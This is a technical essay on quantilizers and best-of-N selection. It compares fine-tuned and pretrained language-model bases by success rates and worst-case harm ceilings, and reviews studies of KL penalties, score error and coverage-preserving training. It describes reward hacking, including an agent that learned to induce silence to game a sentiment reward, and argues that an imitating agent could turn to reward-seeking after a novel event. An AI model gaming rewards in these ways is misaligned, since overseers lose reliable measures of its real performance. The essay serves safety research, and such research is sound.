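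Asking the models to state their confidence as a number did not solve the problem. The stated figures were better calibrated after tuning in six of the nine pairings, but they were not better calibrated than the likelihoods in any pairing.

Neither study measured harm, and Proskurina and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about unsafe prompts. The findings are still a reason for caution, because a tuned model that gives too little probability to wrong exam answers may also give too little to harmful human habits. Its likelihoods would then make people look safer than they are.

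### Harms too rare to count

Counting harmful samples takes many draws when q is small. As with good responses, if none of n draws is harmful, h could still be as high as about 3/n. A 1% ceiling at q = 0.01 requires h to be at most 0.0001, and supporting that takes about 30,000 draws with no harmful response. These draws must come from a single prompt, or from a fixed mixture of prompts if the ceiling is meant to hold on average across them.

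A tester can write out a harmful response and use log-probabilities to compute how likely the model is to produce it, even if it would appear only once in a billion samples. This probability is only a lower limit on the harm rate, because other texts do the same harm. If a million variants each have a probability of one in a billion, together they make the harm rate one in a thousand, but a tester can't list them all to add up their probabilities.

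Importance sampling estimates expected harm without listing every possible output. The tester samples from one distribution and weights each sample by its density ratio, which is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. The average of weight times harm is then an unbiased estimate of expected harm under the distribution of interest. Its reliability depends on which distribution the tester samples from, and narrowing makes the estimate unreliable when the tester samples from the narrowed model to estimate harm under the broader one.

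Suppose tuning makes every harmful text 100 times less likely, so that their total probability falls from 0.001 under the pretrained model to 0.00001 under the tuned one. A tester who estimates the pretrained model's harm rate from 10,000 responses drawn from the tuned model will see no harmful text about 90% of the time and report zero. In most of the other cases, the tester will see one, give it a weight of 100, and report 1%, which is ten times too high. Estimating the tuned model's rate from the pretrained model works better. Ten thousand draws from the pretrained model contain about ten harmful texts, and giving each a weight of 0.01 yields the correct rate of 0.00001, whereas the same number of draws from the tuned model would probably contain none. This would fail if tuning had instead introduced harmful texts that the pretrained model almost never writes.

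The same trouble affects a designer who samples from a narrowed model and uses weights to recover the wider base before keeping the top q. A common measure of such weights is the effective sample size, roughly the number of draws divided by the average squared weight. In the three-style example, with the sharpened model as the source and people as the target, the average squared weight is 1.14, so 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 877. If a response involves 50 independent choices like this one, the average squared weight is 1.14⁵⁰, or about 700, and the effective sample size falls to between one and two.

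### Two opposite failures of the KL penalty

The KL penalty in RLHF is the usual alternative to top-q sampling for keeping a model near its base. Training can instead hold the KL divergence within a fixed budget, but neither method caps the increase in any single response's probability. With a budget of 10 nats, an outcome with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 can become certain, which a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 also allows. But the same budget can raise an outcome with a base probability of 1 in 485 million to a little over one half, while the quantilizer can raise it to 1 in 22,000 at most.

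The penalty also depends on the base assigning sensible probabilities in situations its training data did not cover, and those probabilities can be wrong in opposite ways.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied a base that is too certain in simulated robot control. An action there is a set of continuous numbers, and the base is typically a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, trained to maximize the likelihood of expert demonstrations. The variance was reasonable near the demonstrations but collapsed almost to zero away from them, even though the network had the least data there. The penalty for departing from the mean is proportional to the squared distance divided by the variance. As the variance shrinks, the penalty and its gradients explode, and the agent gets pulled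 towards actions that the demonstrations give no good reason to choose.

The researchers fixed the base's mean at a policy that reached 60% of the best performance and changed only the variance. Smaller variances gave larger penalties and gradients, and learning became unstable or stalled. Setting a minimum variance stopped the penalty from blowing up but did not fix the problem, because the agent still had to stay near a poor mean. The researchers replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the Gaussian process's variance led to success rates near 100%. With the same mean but variances from several kinds of neural network, success rates reached 20% at most.

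Language models choose among discrete tokens, so this exact collapse can't happen to them, but their log probability ratios also have no upper limit. In the coding example, the narrowed base gives the clean fix a probability of 0.004, where the original gave it 0.08. A policy that always gives the clean fix has a KL divergence of 5.5 nats from the narrowed base and 2.5 from the original. The divergence is infinite if the reference model gives zero probability to an answer the policy can produce, as can happen under top-p sampling. By analogy, a KL penalty towards a narrowed model could make training preserve that model's habits on prompts where they are bad.

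Cohen and colleagues study a base that spreads its probability too widely. A good predictor has to stay uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it leaves some probability on actions that the people it imitates would never take, and an agent trained for reward can seek out those actions. Their formal argument assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the human data, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program that describes the humans, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues maximum reward. No past data can distinguish the two. If the extra code is 100 bits long, the second program keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first one's weight, so the agent can switch to reward-seeking behaviour after the event and diverge from the base by at most about 69 nats in total, however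 long it goes on acting. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model, as both the base and the environment. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the agent when the student's lines sounded positive. The KL budget covered the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few lines, after which staying silent added little KL because the conversation so far made silence likely. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward silence but couldn't sustain it completely. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained base's conversations over the 20-nat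 agent's in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

The researchers find it implausible that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 looks like this, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than its 10-nat distance from the model suggested. That gap is the factor k again, measured on a harmless habit. The experiment shows that an optimizer can use a simple pattern when a predictive model gives it enough probability. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that strategies with near-maximal reward are generally simple. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose, so a small divergence per token is not very reassuring.

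Top-q sampling is less prone to this failure if it ranks whole conversations. If Mixtral gives complete silence a probability of 1 in 22,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns it at most 0.5% of the time. If it quantilizes each reply separately, the protection weakens with every reply. At q = 0.2, ten replies can add 16 nats of divergence, which is more than the smaller of the two budgets.

The two groups propose opposite remedies. Rudner and colleagues want a base that becomes less certain away from its data, so that the agent is free to explore, which is reasonable in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. Cohen and colleagues want a base that withholds probability there, because one unfamiliar action could be a disaster. A narrowed language model could have both faults, giving too little probability to good but unusual answers while giving some simple, inhuman pattern enough that the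 agent could still choose it.

Cohen and colleagues favour a remedy that would bring k down to 1. Their system keeps every model of the human demonstrator that is still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one plausible model gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the system gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. These add up to 0.85, and the system asks a person for help the other 15% of the time. No action gets more probability than the demonstrator gives it as long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, which they show happens with high probability under suitable settings.

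A quantilizer could draw from such a base and treat the request for help as one more action, presumably a harmless one. The ceiling on harm would then be h/q, where h is the human harm rate, with no correction for k. The designer could not discard the requests and draw again without raising this ceiling, because rescaling the remaining 0.85 to one multiplies every probability by 1.18. k could then be as high as 1.18, or as high as 10 on a prompt where the plausible models agree on only a tenth of the probability. Taking the lowest probability also lowers the good mass wherever the models disagree about a good answer. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to compute this base for a real language model. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible.

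## When lost utility outweighs the harm avoided

Narrowing usually lowers a base's harm rate, but on some prompts it lowers the good mass too. Whether that is a good trade depends on which of the two falls further. With a reliable score, a quantilizer succeeds with probability g/q when q is at least g, so a designer who wants a success rate of s has to set q = g/s. Putting that q into the ceiling on harm gives

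$$\frac{h}{q} = s\,\frac{h}{g}.$$

The designer wants the same s from either base, so only h/g matters. Write B for the broad base and S for the narrowed one. The narrowed base has the lower ceiling exactly when

$$\frac{h_B}{h_S} > \frac{g_B}{g_S},$$

which means that narrowing has to cut harm by a larger factor than it cuts good mass. The numbers below are invented.

| Base | Good mass g | Harm rate h | q for certain success | Ceiling on harm at that q |
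|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Mildly narrowed | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 5% |
| Severely narrowed | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 20% |

Both narrowed bases cause a tenth as much harm per draw as the broad base. The mildly narrowed base keeps a fifth of the broad base's good mass, so its ceiling on harm is half the broad base's. The severely narrowed base keeps only a twentieth, so its ceiling is twice the broad base's. The reduction in harm and the loss of good mass cancel when the narrowed base's good mass is 0.001, a tenth of the broad base's.

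A "good" response here is one that does the task, but it can also do harm, as when a bug fix passes every test and opens a security hole. When q = g and the score is reliable, the quantilizer returns only good responses. Its harm reaches the ceiling if all of the base's harmful responses are also good.

When harm is all or nothing, h/g is the number of harmful draws the base makes for each good one. In the worst case, lowering q multiplies the rates of harmful and good draws by the same factor until q reaches g, so the ratio doesn't change over that range. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generative model to the extent that it is more powerful. This holds for a fixed base under worst-case assumptions, but switching to a base with a smaller h/g gives the same success rate with a lower ceiling on harm.

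The test applies to each prompt separately, because averages can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raises g from 0.1 to 0.9 on 70% of prompts and cuts it to 0.001 on the rest. Suppose it also cuts h from 0.001 to 0.0001 everywhere. Average good mass then rises sixfold and the harm rate falls tenfold. But if the designer sets q = g on each prompt, the average ceiling rises from 1% to 3%, because the ceiling is 10% on the prompts where g fell to 0.001.

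### One q for every prompt

A designer seldom knows g for each prompt and may have to settle on a single q. Let U be the value of a success and L the loss from a harm. In the worst case, a quantilizer is then worth

$$U\min\left(1,\frac{g}{q}\right) - L\,\frac{h}{q}.$$

Each cell below gives the success rate and then the ceiling on harm, for the same three invented bases.

| q | Broad | Mildly narrowed | Severely narrowed |
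|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50%, 5% | 10%, 0.5% | 2.5%, 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 100%, 20% | 40%, 2% | 10%, 2% |
| 0.002 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 5% | 25%, 5% |
| 0.0005 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 20% | 100%, 20% |

When q is above both good masses, as in the first row, both bases lose success in proportion to g. The narrowed base is worth more if

$$\frac{L}{U} > \frac{g_B - g_S}{h_B - h_S}.$$

The mildly narrowed base beats the broad one when L/U is above 8.9, and the severely narrowed base does so above 10.6. The broad base has negative value once L/U passes 10, and the severely narrowed one once it passes 5. So the severely narrowed base beats the broad one only where both do more damage than good and the designer should run neither. The mildly narrowed base is better than the broad one and worth running for any L/U between 8.9 and 20. In general, when q is above both good masses, a narrowed base that fails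 the ratio test can beat the broad one only where both have negative value.

When q lies between the two good masses, the broad base succeeds every time, so its good mass beyond q brings no benefit. The narrowed base then wins if L/U > (q − g_S)/(h_B − h_S), which is 3.3 for the mildly narrowed base at q = 0.005 and 5 for the severely narrowed one. When q is below both good masses, the two bases succeed equally often and the narrowed one wins at any L.

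Using a fixed q can therefore make the narrowed base look better than it is. If L = 4U and q = 0.002, the severely narrowed base is worth 0.05U and the broad one −1U. With weaker selection, at q = 0.01, the broad base is worth 0.6U, while the severely narrowed base is worth only 0.2U at its own best setting, q = 0.0005. As long as a base is worth running at all, its best q equals its good mass, and its value there is U − L·h/g. A designer who can tune q separately for each base can again compare them with the ratio test.

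### Harm that ranks high and harm that does not

If t is the share of the base's expected harm h that ranks in the top q, the quantilizer's expected harm is exactly th/q. The ceiling assumes the worst case, t = 1, where all the harm sits above the cut-off. If harm is unrelated to the score, then t = q and the quantilizer does the same expected harm as the base, however small q is. If the score ranks harmful responses low, t can be zero.

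This changes how bad a harm must be for narrowing to be worthwhile. At q = 0.005, the severely narrowed base is better than the broad one in the worst case when one harm outweighs five successes. If harm is unrelated to the score, the broad base does harm 0.1% of the time instead of 20%, and the narrowed base is better only when one harm outweighs a thousand successes. The designer could instead lower q to 0.0005, where the narrowed base succeeds every time and does harm 0.01% of the time. Selection adds no harm here, but it takes about twenty times as many samples as the broad base needs, and the score has to stay reliable that far into the tail.

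Fine-tuning can also change t. Suppose only a tenth of the broad base's harmful responses rank in its top 1%, and the rest are crude failures that score lower. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer does harm 1% of the time, a tenth of the 10% ceiling. Suppose also that tuning removes the crude failures and leaves the plausible ones, so that the mildly narrowed base has h = 0.0001, with all of its harmful responses in the top 0.2%. At q = 0.002 its quantilizer does harm 5% of the time, so the actual harm rises fivefold even though the ceiling falls to 5%. Lowering the base's harm rate does little to reduce actual harm if the responses that tuning removes already scored too low to be selected. A designer can check for this by collecting harmful samples from each base and seeing where they rank by score.

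The best available measurement of how selection affects harm comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-N on a model that turns camera images and an instruction into short sequences of robot actions. Every five control steps, the model proposed N sequences, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it, weighting predicted safety violations and task progress equally. The researchers added errors to the verifier's simulation, such as noise of about 10 centimetres in object positions or an arm that responded too strongly. They tested 60 simulated cases ten times each.

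Across all the cases and errors, raising N from 1 to 75 lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free verifier, it fell to 4.5%. Best-of-75 can make any single action sequence up to 75 times as likely, but it's unsurprising that violations didn't rise on average, because the score penalizes predicted violations. Violations did rise in groups that the researchers picked because they showed the problem. The rate rose from 10% to 18% on one set of tasks near simulated human hands as N went from 30 to 75, and from 40% to 80% on a banana-placing task as N went from 5 to 50.

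Khattar and colleagues also isolated the harms that the score does not detect. They reran the selection on saved decisions, discarding every candidate the verifier predicted to be unsafe and taking the best of the rest, so any unsafe choice that remained was one the verifier had missed. These rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75, a factor of 1.7, while the cap on amplification rose by a factor of 15. Part of the rise may come from decisions where the verifier predicted none of the first five candidates to be safe, which the count left out. The missed harms thus fall between the two extremes, since selection multiplies them, but by much less than the cap allows.

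### A score that makes mistakes

The ratio test so far assumes that the score identifies every good response, and errors in the score matter more when the base is narrowed. Suppose true reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for any other, and the score's mean squared error over the base's draws is 0.0004. The score could then be exactly right on 99.96% of draws and off by 1 on the other 0.04%. If those errors all fall on good responses, a quantilizer with q = g succeeds 96% of the time on the broad base, where good responses make up 1% of draws. It succeeds 80% of the time on the mildly narrowed base and 20% on the severely narrowed one, where the errors could cover four fifths of the good responses.

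Huang, Block and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their coverage coefficient C is the average, over a target policy's responses, of how many times likelier the target makes a response than the base does. When the target is the base restricted to its good responses, C = 1/g. Let ε² be the score's mean squared error over the base's draws. For any method that works only from samples, their probabilities and their scores, there is a problem on which it falls short of a target with coverage at most C by at least

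$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ε² = 0.0004, this floor is 0.05 at the broad base's coverage, 0.11 at the mildly narrowed base's and 0.22 at the severely narrowed base's. More computation cannot lower it. If the good mass falls twentyfold, the designer would need a score with a twentieth of the mean squared error to restore the original floor. The result is for a worst-case problem, and ε² will differ between bases, since a reward model may be more accurate on the familiar outputs of a tuned model.

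A quantilizer with q = g comes within a factor of eight of this floor. Both it and the target stay within the cap of 1/q, so the average size of the score's error under either is at most ε/√q. The quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as the target's, so its true reward falls short of the target's by at most 2ε/√q. In the example, this guarantees a success rate of at least 60% with the broad base, but it guarantees nothing with the severely narrowed base because the permitted shortfall is larger than one.

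Best-of-N does worse in the worst case, because N sets both how many responses it examines and how far it reaches into the tail. Huang and colleagues construct problems where the shortfall grows with the square root of N, as their upper bound allows. Even at the best N, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the floor shrinks as ε. They propose an algorithm with separate settings for the number of samples and how far the result may move from the base. A quantilizer already allows this, because the designer sets n and q separately.

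Their experiments show how much the quality of the score matters. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy from best-of-8,192 over the base, a small language model called Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
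| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The MMLU loss is about the size of its margin of error. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, accuracy improved at small N and then declined. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point a hacking threshold, and notes that when stronger selection on the proxy always lowers the true reward, the best policy is the base with no selection.

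A threshold like this prevents us from compensating for a narrowed base by lowering q. If a score is reliable only down to q = 0.01, the broad base in the example still succeeds every time, but the two narrowed ones succeed 20% and 5% of the time. The same reasoning can favour a narrowed base on other prompts. If tuning has raised g from 0.002 to 0.5, a mediocre score is good enough for the tuned model but not for the pretrained one.

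Khattar and colleagues report a case where score error removed the benefit of search. In a frying-pan placement task, the robot finished safely every time with a perfect verifier, but almost never when the verifier used noisy object positions, even at N = 75. Neither version violated a safety constraint. The base policy could evidently produce the right actions, but selecting by the noisy score missed them.

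They also tried a milder selection rule, similar in spirit to a quantilizer. At N = 75, they drew the final choice at random, with probabilities that increased with the score and were spread over several high-scoring candidates. With the over-responsive simulation, one setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. Gains were similar with the under-responsive simulation and smaller with position noise. No single setting was best for every kind of error, and very weak selection lost most of the benefit.

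### How much selection a task can repay

Many tasks have no pass mark, and a better answer is worth more. For this case, Carey splits the value of an action into the score and a hidden part, and asks which strategy has the best guarantee given what the designer knows about the hidden part. If the hidden part can be very bad but never better than some fixed amount, quantilizing has the best guarantee. If it can be very good but never worse than some fixed amount, either maximizing the score or imitation does, depending on the numbers. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation guarantees anything.

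The second case is a reason to skip the quantilizer when the worst outcome is mild. For a slogan or a birthday poem, a designer loses little by taking the highest-scoring response, so the narrowed base's safety advantage hardly matters. Fixing a bug fits the first case better, because the tests cover most of what a good fix achieves but miss many ways a fix can do damage.

Suppose the hidden part is never positive, and let h be its average size under the base, in the same units as the score. Imitation guarantees the base's average score minus h, and the quantilizer guarantees its own expected score minus h/q. Quantilizing therefore has the better guarantee when it raises the expected score by more than h(1/q − 1). The following comparison assumes that scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

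| q | Gain in expected score | Extra harm allowed for | Largest h at which selection pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80σ | h | 0.80σ |
| 0.25 | 1.27σ | 3h | 0.42σ |
| 0.1 | 1.75σ | 9h | 0.19σ |
| 0.01 | 2.67σ | 99h | 0.027σ |

Keeping the top half of the base brings nearly a third of the gain from keeping the top 1%, with about a hundredth of the extra risk. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the score by less than one standard deviation but allows ten times as much harm. Modest selection is the natural choice for such tasks unless the base is very safe.

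Narrowing lowers both h and σ, and its effect on the average score matters here too. In another invented example, a broad base has σ = 1 and h = 0.1, and a narrowed one has a third of the spread and a tenth of the harm. The broad base does best near q = 0.2, where it guarantees its average score plus about 0.9. The narrowed base does best near q = 0.07, where it guarantees its own average plus about 0.5. The narrowed base therefore has the better guarantee if tuning raised the average score by more than about 0.4, which is less than half of the broad base's standard deviation. An instruction-tuned model often gives much better single answers than its pretrained parent, and on graded tasks the increase may well be large enough.

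Carey's experiments do not show that modest selection works, though. The one clear gain over imitation came on the hopping task at q = 0.01, and larger values of q did not substantially improve on imitation there. Carey expected that gain because demonstrations that scored higher on the proxy reward, how far the robot leaned forward, were also better by the true measure. In video pinball, the score showed no clear trend as q fell.

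Strong selection was harder in this setup than it is when sampling a language model. Carey ranked recordings of human play and trained a network to imitate the top fraction. He had 3,835 recordings for the hopper, 901 for the car task and 380 for pinball, so the top 1% was about 38, 9 and 4 recordings. A network trained on four recordings may play badly for reasons unrelated to quantilizing. It may also take actions that none of the players took, in which case the cap no longer holds exactly, as Carey acknowledges.

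The experiments suggest that selection helps when the proxy tracks quality among ordinary behaviours, and that otherwise it may do nothing even at a safe q. A designer can easily test this on a language model by drawing a few hundred responses, having people grade a sample, and seeing whether the top tenth by proxy score is better than the rest. If it isn't, there is no reason to use a quantilizer with either base.

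### Harm and coverage on the same checkpoints

Applying the ratio test to real models requires a harm rate and a pass@N curve for both a broad checkpoint and a narrowed one, measured on the same prompts. No published study appears to report both measurements for the same pair of checkpoints, though several report one of them.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much instruction tuning reduces harm. On 20 harmful requests, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B complied 75% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 57%. For Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 88% and 30%. If harm fell by the same ratio on ordinary requests, tuning would have to preserve at least three quarters of the 8B model's good mass, or a third of the 3B model's, to pass the ratio test. Both reductions are much smaller than the tenfold one in the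 invented example. But refusing is the right answer to all 20 requests, so these rates are little evidence about ordinary tasks, such as a bug fix that happens to open a security hole. Tuning doesn't ensure a low rate either, since Mistral-7B-Instruct complied 95% of the time.

A single answer per request also gives a poor picture of the harm that selection could reach. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five instruction-tuned models. They first took the most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. The figures are the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

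| Model | Most likely answer | Any of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is the equivalent of pass@N for harmful answers. By the same arithmetic, the worst-case harm rate of a quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 is between 1 and about 1.6 times the figure shown, which is 18% to 28% for Olmo-3-7B and at least 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. The worst case is realistic for these requests if the score rewards doing what the user asked. The curves can also cross, as pass@N curves do. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples each. Comparing two bases by their single-draw harm rates could therefore lead to choosing the wrong one for a strong quantilizer.

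Angell and colleagues also offer a way to measure h with fewer samples. They use importance sampling, drawing from a version of the model made less safe by shifting its internal activations. With 500 samples, they estimated harm rates near one in ten thousand. They found that harmless rewordings of a request could change its harm rate by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured on one wording is weak evidence about the rate on another.

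Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, come closest to measuring both utility and harm. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on tasks with checkable answers, such as grade-school mathematics and yes-or-no reading questions. After each of five epochs, they measured accuracy on the task and the share of harmful replies to 1,840 unsafe questions. Accuracy rose throughout for nearly all the models, while harmfulness generally got worse in the first epoch or two and then improved. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as at the start, a 4-billion one was less harmful, and only the smallest was more harmful on average. The study measured accuracy on single answers, so we can't tell from it whether the later epochs reduced coverage, as further training did in the pass@N experiments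 on MATH.

A model can become so narrow that its harm rate looks high because its answers make no sense. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions also answered the unsafe questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge rated many of these replies harmful.

More training does not always reduce harm, either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that even benign fine-tuning can make models less safe and safety evaluations less consistent. In one experiment, a Llama model trained on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, fulfilled more unsafe requests with each additional epoch. A base that narrows in this way fails the ratio test unless its good mass grows faster than its harm. The paper also gives an example in which the same model scolded a user for a harmful request in one reply and made racist remarks in the next. *Evaluation and Restoration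 of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) allows for such variation by sampling eight answers to each of 200 prompts. Across four versions of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, between 9.9% and 15.4% of answers were unsafe.

### The case for each base

Someone who accepts everything above can still prefer a narrow base. When a quantilizer fails on a hard prompt, it usually gives a weak answer, and the user can notice this and ask a person instead. A harm may be invisible, permanent, or missing from the designer's list, and the designer may not know how large L is. MIRI gives the example of a system told to cut cancer rates that could do so by giving people another terminal illness. If the base gives such a plan almost no probability, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. A designer who fears such plans may reasonably give up some ingenious cures to make the plans even less likely.

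A narrow base may also be better at declining. Suppose the mildly narrowed base gives a polite refusal on 30% of draws, the broad base does so on 0.1%, and the score ranks refusals just below good answers. At q = 0.02, the narrowed base returns a good answer 10% of the time and declines the rest. The broad base returns a good answer 50% of the time, declines 5% of the time, and gives a wrong answer the other 45%. If a wrong answer loses as much utility as a good one gains, the narrowed base has the higher expected utility, 0.1U against 0.05U, before counting any harm. But a designer can add the same behaviour to the broad base by returning nothing whenever the chosen response scores too low. This only lowers the probability of other responses, so the ceiling on harm still holds. The broad base then gives a good answer half the time and no wrong ones, provided the score separates good answers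 from wrong ones.

Whether a weaker quantilizer is safer also depends on what users do after a failure. If they give up, a quantilizer that succeeds 2.5% of the time does little harm. If they ask again until they get what they want, the worst-case expected number of harms per success is h/q per attempt times q/g attempts, or h/g. That is one harm for every five successes with the severely narrowed base, against one for every ten with the broad base. The weaker system is then more dangerous, despite its low harm rate per request.

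The argument for a broad base is that designers have other ways to remove harm but few ways to restore an answer the base no longer gives. A separate filter that caught half of the broad base's harmful responses before ranking would lower its ceiling from 10% to about 5%, matching the mildly narrowed base. This works only for harms the filter can detect, and the filter's errors must differ from the score's. In the robot experiments, filtering on the verifier's own safety predictions left exactly the unsafe actions that the verifier had rated safe, and more of them as N grew. For harms nobody anticipated, a low base probability may be the only protection available.

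For routine requests, where one answer in ten is good enough under either base, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 succeeds equally often with both, so the designer should take the base with less harm. For hard problems, where a pretrained model finds a solution once in a hundred tries and the tuned one once in two thousand, the tuned base is safer at the same success rate only if its harm rate is more than twenty times lower. In the comparisons of paired pretrained and tuned models so far, tuning cut harm about 1.3-fold and 3-fold, measured on harmful requests.

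## Ways to win back coverage

Fine-tuning lowers the probability of many good answers without removing them, and researchers have proposed ways to raise those probabilities again during training, when choosing a checkpoint, or when sampling. Each remedy changes the quantilizer's base distribution. The harm ceiling is still h/q, but the designer has to measure the harm rate h again for the new base. By the break-even condition, a remedy helps on a prompt if it multiplies the good mass by more than it multiplies the harm rate.

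### Training for a known number of draws

After finding that pass@256 fell over four epochs of SFT, Chen, Raventós and colleagues proposed direct coverage optimization (DCO). Let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's reference answer. The chance that at least one of N draws is that answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the DCO loss is its negative logarithm:

$$\ell = -\log\left(1-(1-p)^N\right).$$

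At N = 1 this is the cross-entropy loss. For larger N, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$F(N,p) = \frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N},$$

which falls from 1 towards 0 as p rises. At N = 256, F is 0.88 when p is 0.1%, 0.21 when p is 1% and 0.03 when p is 2%. Training therefore has almost no effect on an answer that 256 draws would very probably include anyway. For a quantilizer with a reliable score, the matching rule is to train with cross-entropy until p reaches q and then stop, because the chance of returning the answer is min(1, p/q). DCO with N = 1/q is a smooth version of that rule.

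The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on direct answers to MATH problems, using DCO with several values of N. With N = 256, the model was much less confident in its likeliest answers than after cross-entropy training. For each number of draws at test time, the best model was one trained with a similar N, and models trained for many draws did worse when given only a few. A designer should therefore choose q before training.

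DCO takes more computation when the model writes out its reasoning, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that leads to it. The researchers estimated that probability during training by sampling 64 solutions per problem, which took roughly ten times the computation of the training step itself. They skipped problems that the model already solved more than about 10% of the time.

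| Epochs | pass@1, cross-entropy | pass@1, DCO | pass@64, cross-entropy | pass@64, DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 7.8% | 60.9% | 64.3% |

A designer who stopped cross-entropy training at the best of these epochs would get 61.7% on pass@64, so DCO's real advantage is 2.6 points.

Gains were also small in theorem proving, where the proof assistant Lean checks each step the model proposes. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and gave it about 4,000 attempts per theorem. On MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, DCO applied to whole proofs raised the success rate from 37.4% to 38.7%. They then applied the factor F to each step separately, which keeps the model's confidence in any one step from rising far above 1/N_eff, where they choose N_eff. The best setting,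 N_eff = 8, reached 39.5%, but settings of 16 and 32 did no better than cross-entropy. At N_eff = 8, a four-step proof has a probability of about 1 in 4,000, so 4,000 attempts can find it. At N_eff = 32, its probability is about 1 in a million.

None of these experiments measured harm, and there is reason to expect DCO to lower it less than cross-entropy does. Suppose a pretrained model gives a good reference answer a probability of 0.1% and harmful answers 1%, and training takes probability from all other answers in proportion. If cross-entropy raises the reference answer to 90%, the harm rate falls to 0.1%. With DCO at N = 256, the reference answer levels off near 2%, which leaves the harm rate at 0.98%. A quantilizer with q = 1/256 and a reliable score returns the good answer with either model. Its harm ceiling, h/q, is 26% on the cross-entropy model but above 100% on the DCO model, where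 it guarantees nothing. DCO puts more probability on good answers for prompts where cross-entropy would have made the model confident and wrong, but it reduces harm less on prompts where that confidence would have been justified.

### Losses that preserve entropy

A cross-entropy step lowers the score of every alternative to the reference token in proportion to that alternative's probability. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss called GEM that protects the less likely alternatives. GEM lowers each score in proportion to the token's probability in a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, made by raising every probability to the power 1/β, with β between 0 and 1, and rescaling. If the reference token has a probability of 99% and its only alternative has 1%, GEM with β = 0.7 lowers the alternative's score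 about a seventh as much as cross-entropy does.

Li and colleagues prove that the ideal model under GEM is the data distribution with each probability raised to the power β and rescaled. This distribution is flatter than the data, which makes rare harmful tokens more likely. If a step has two possible tokens and the harmful one appears in 0.1% of the example responses, the ideal GEM model with β = 0.7 produces it 0.79% of the time, so the ratio k between the model's probability and the trusted one is nearly 8. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proved that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy applied to the model at temperature β. Sampling the ideal GEM model at temperature 0.7 would therefore recover the data distribution and bring k back to 1. They point out that real fine-tuning stops well short of this ideal, so a trained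 GEM model differs from a cross-entropy model sampled at a higher temperature.

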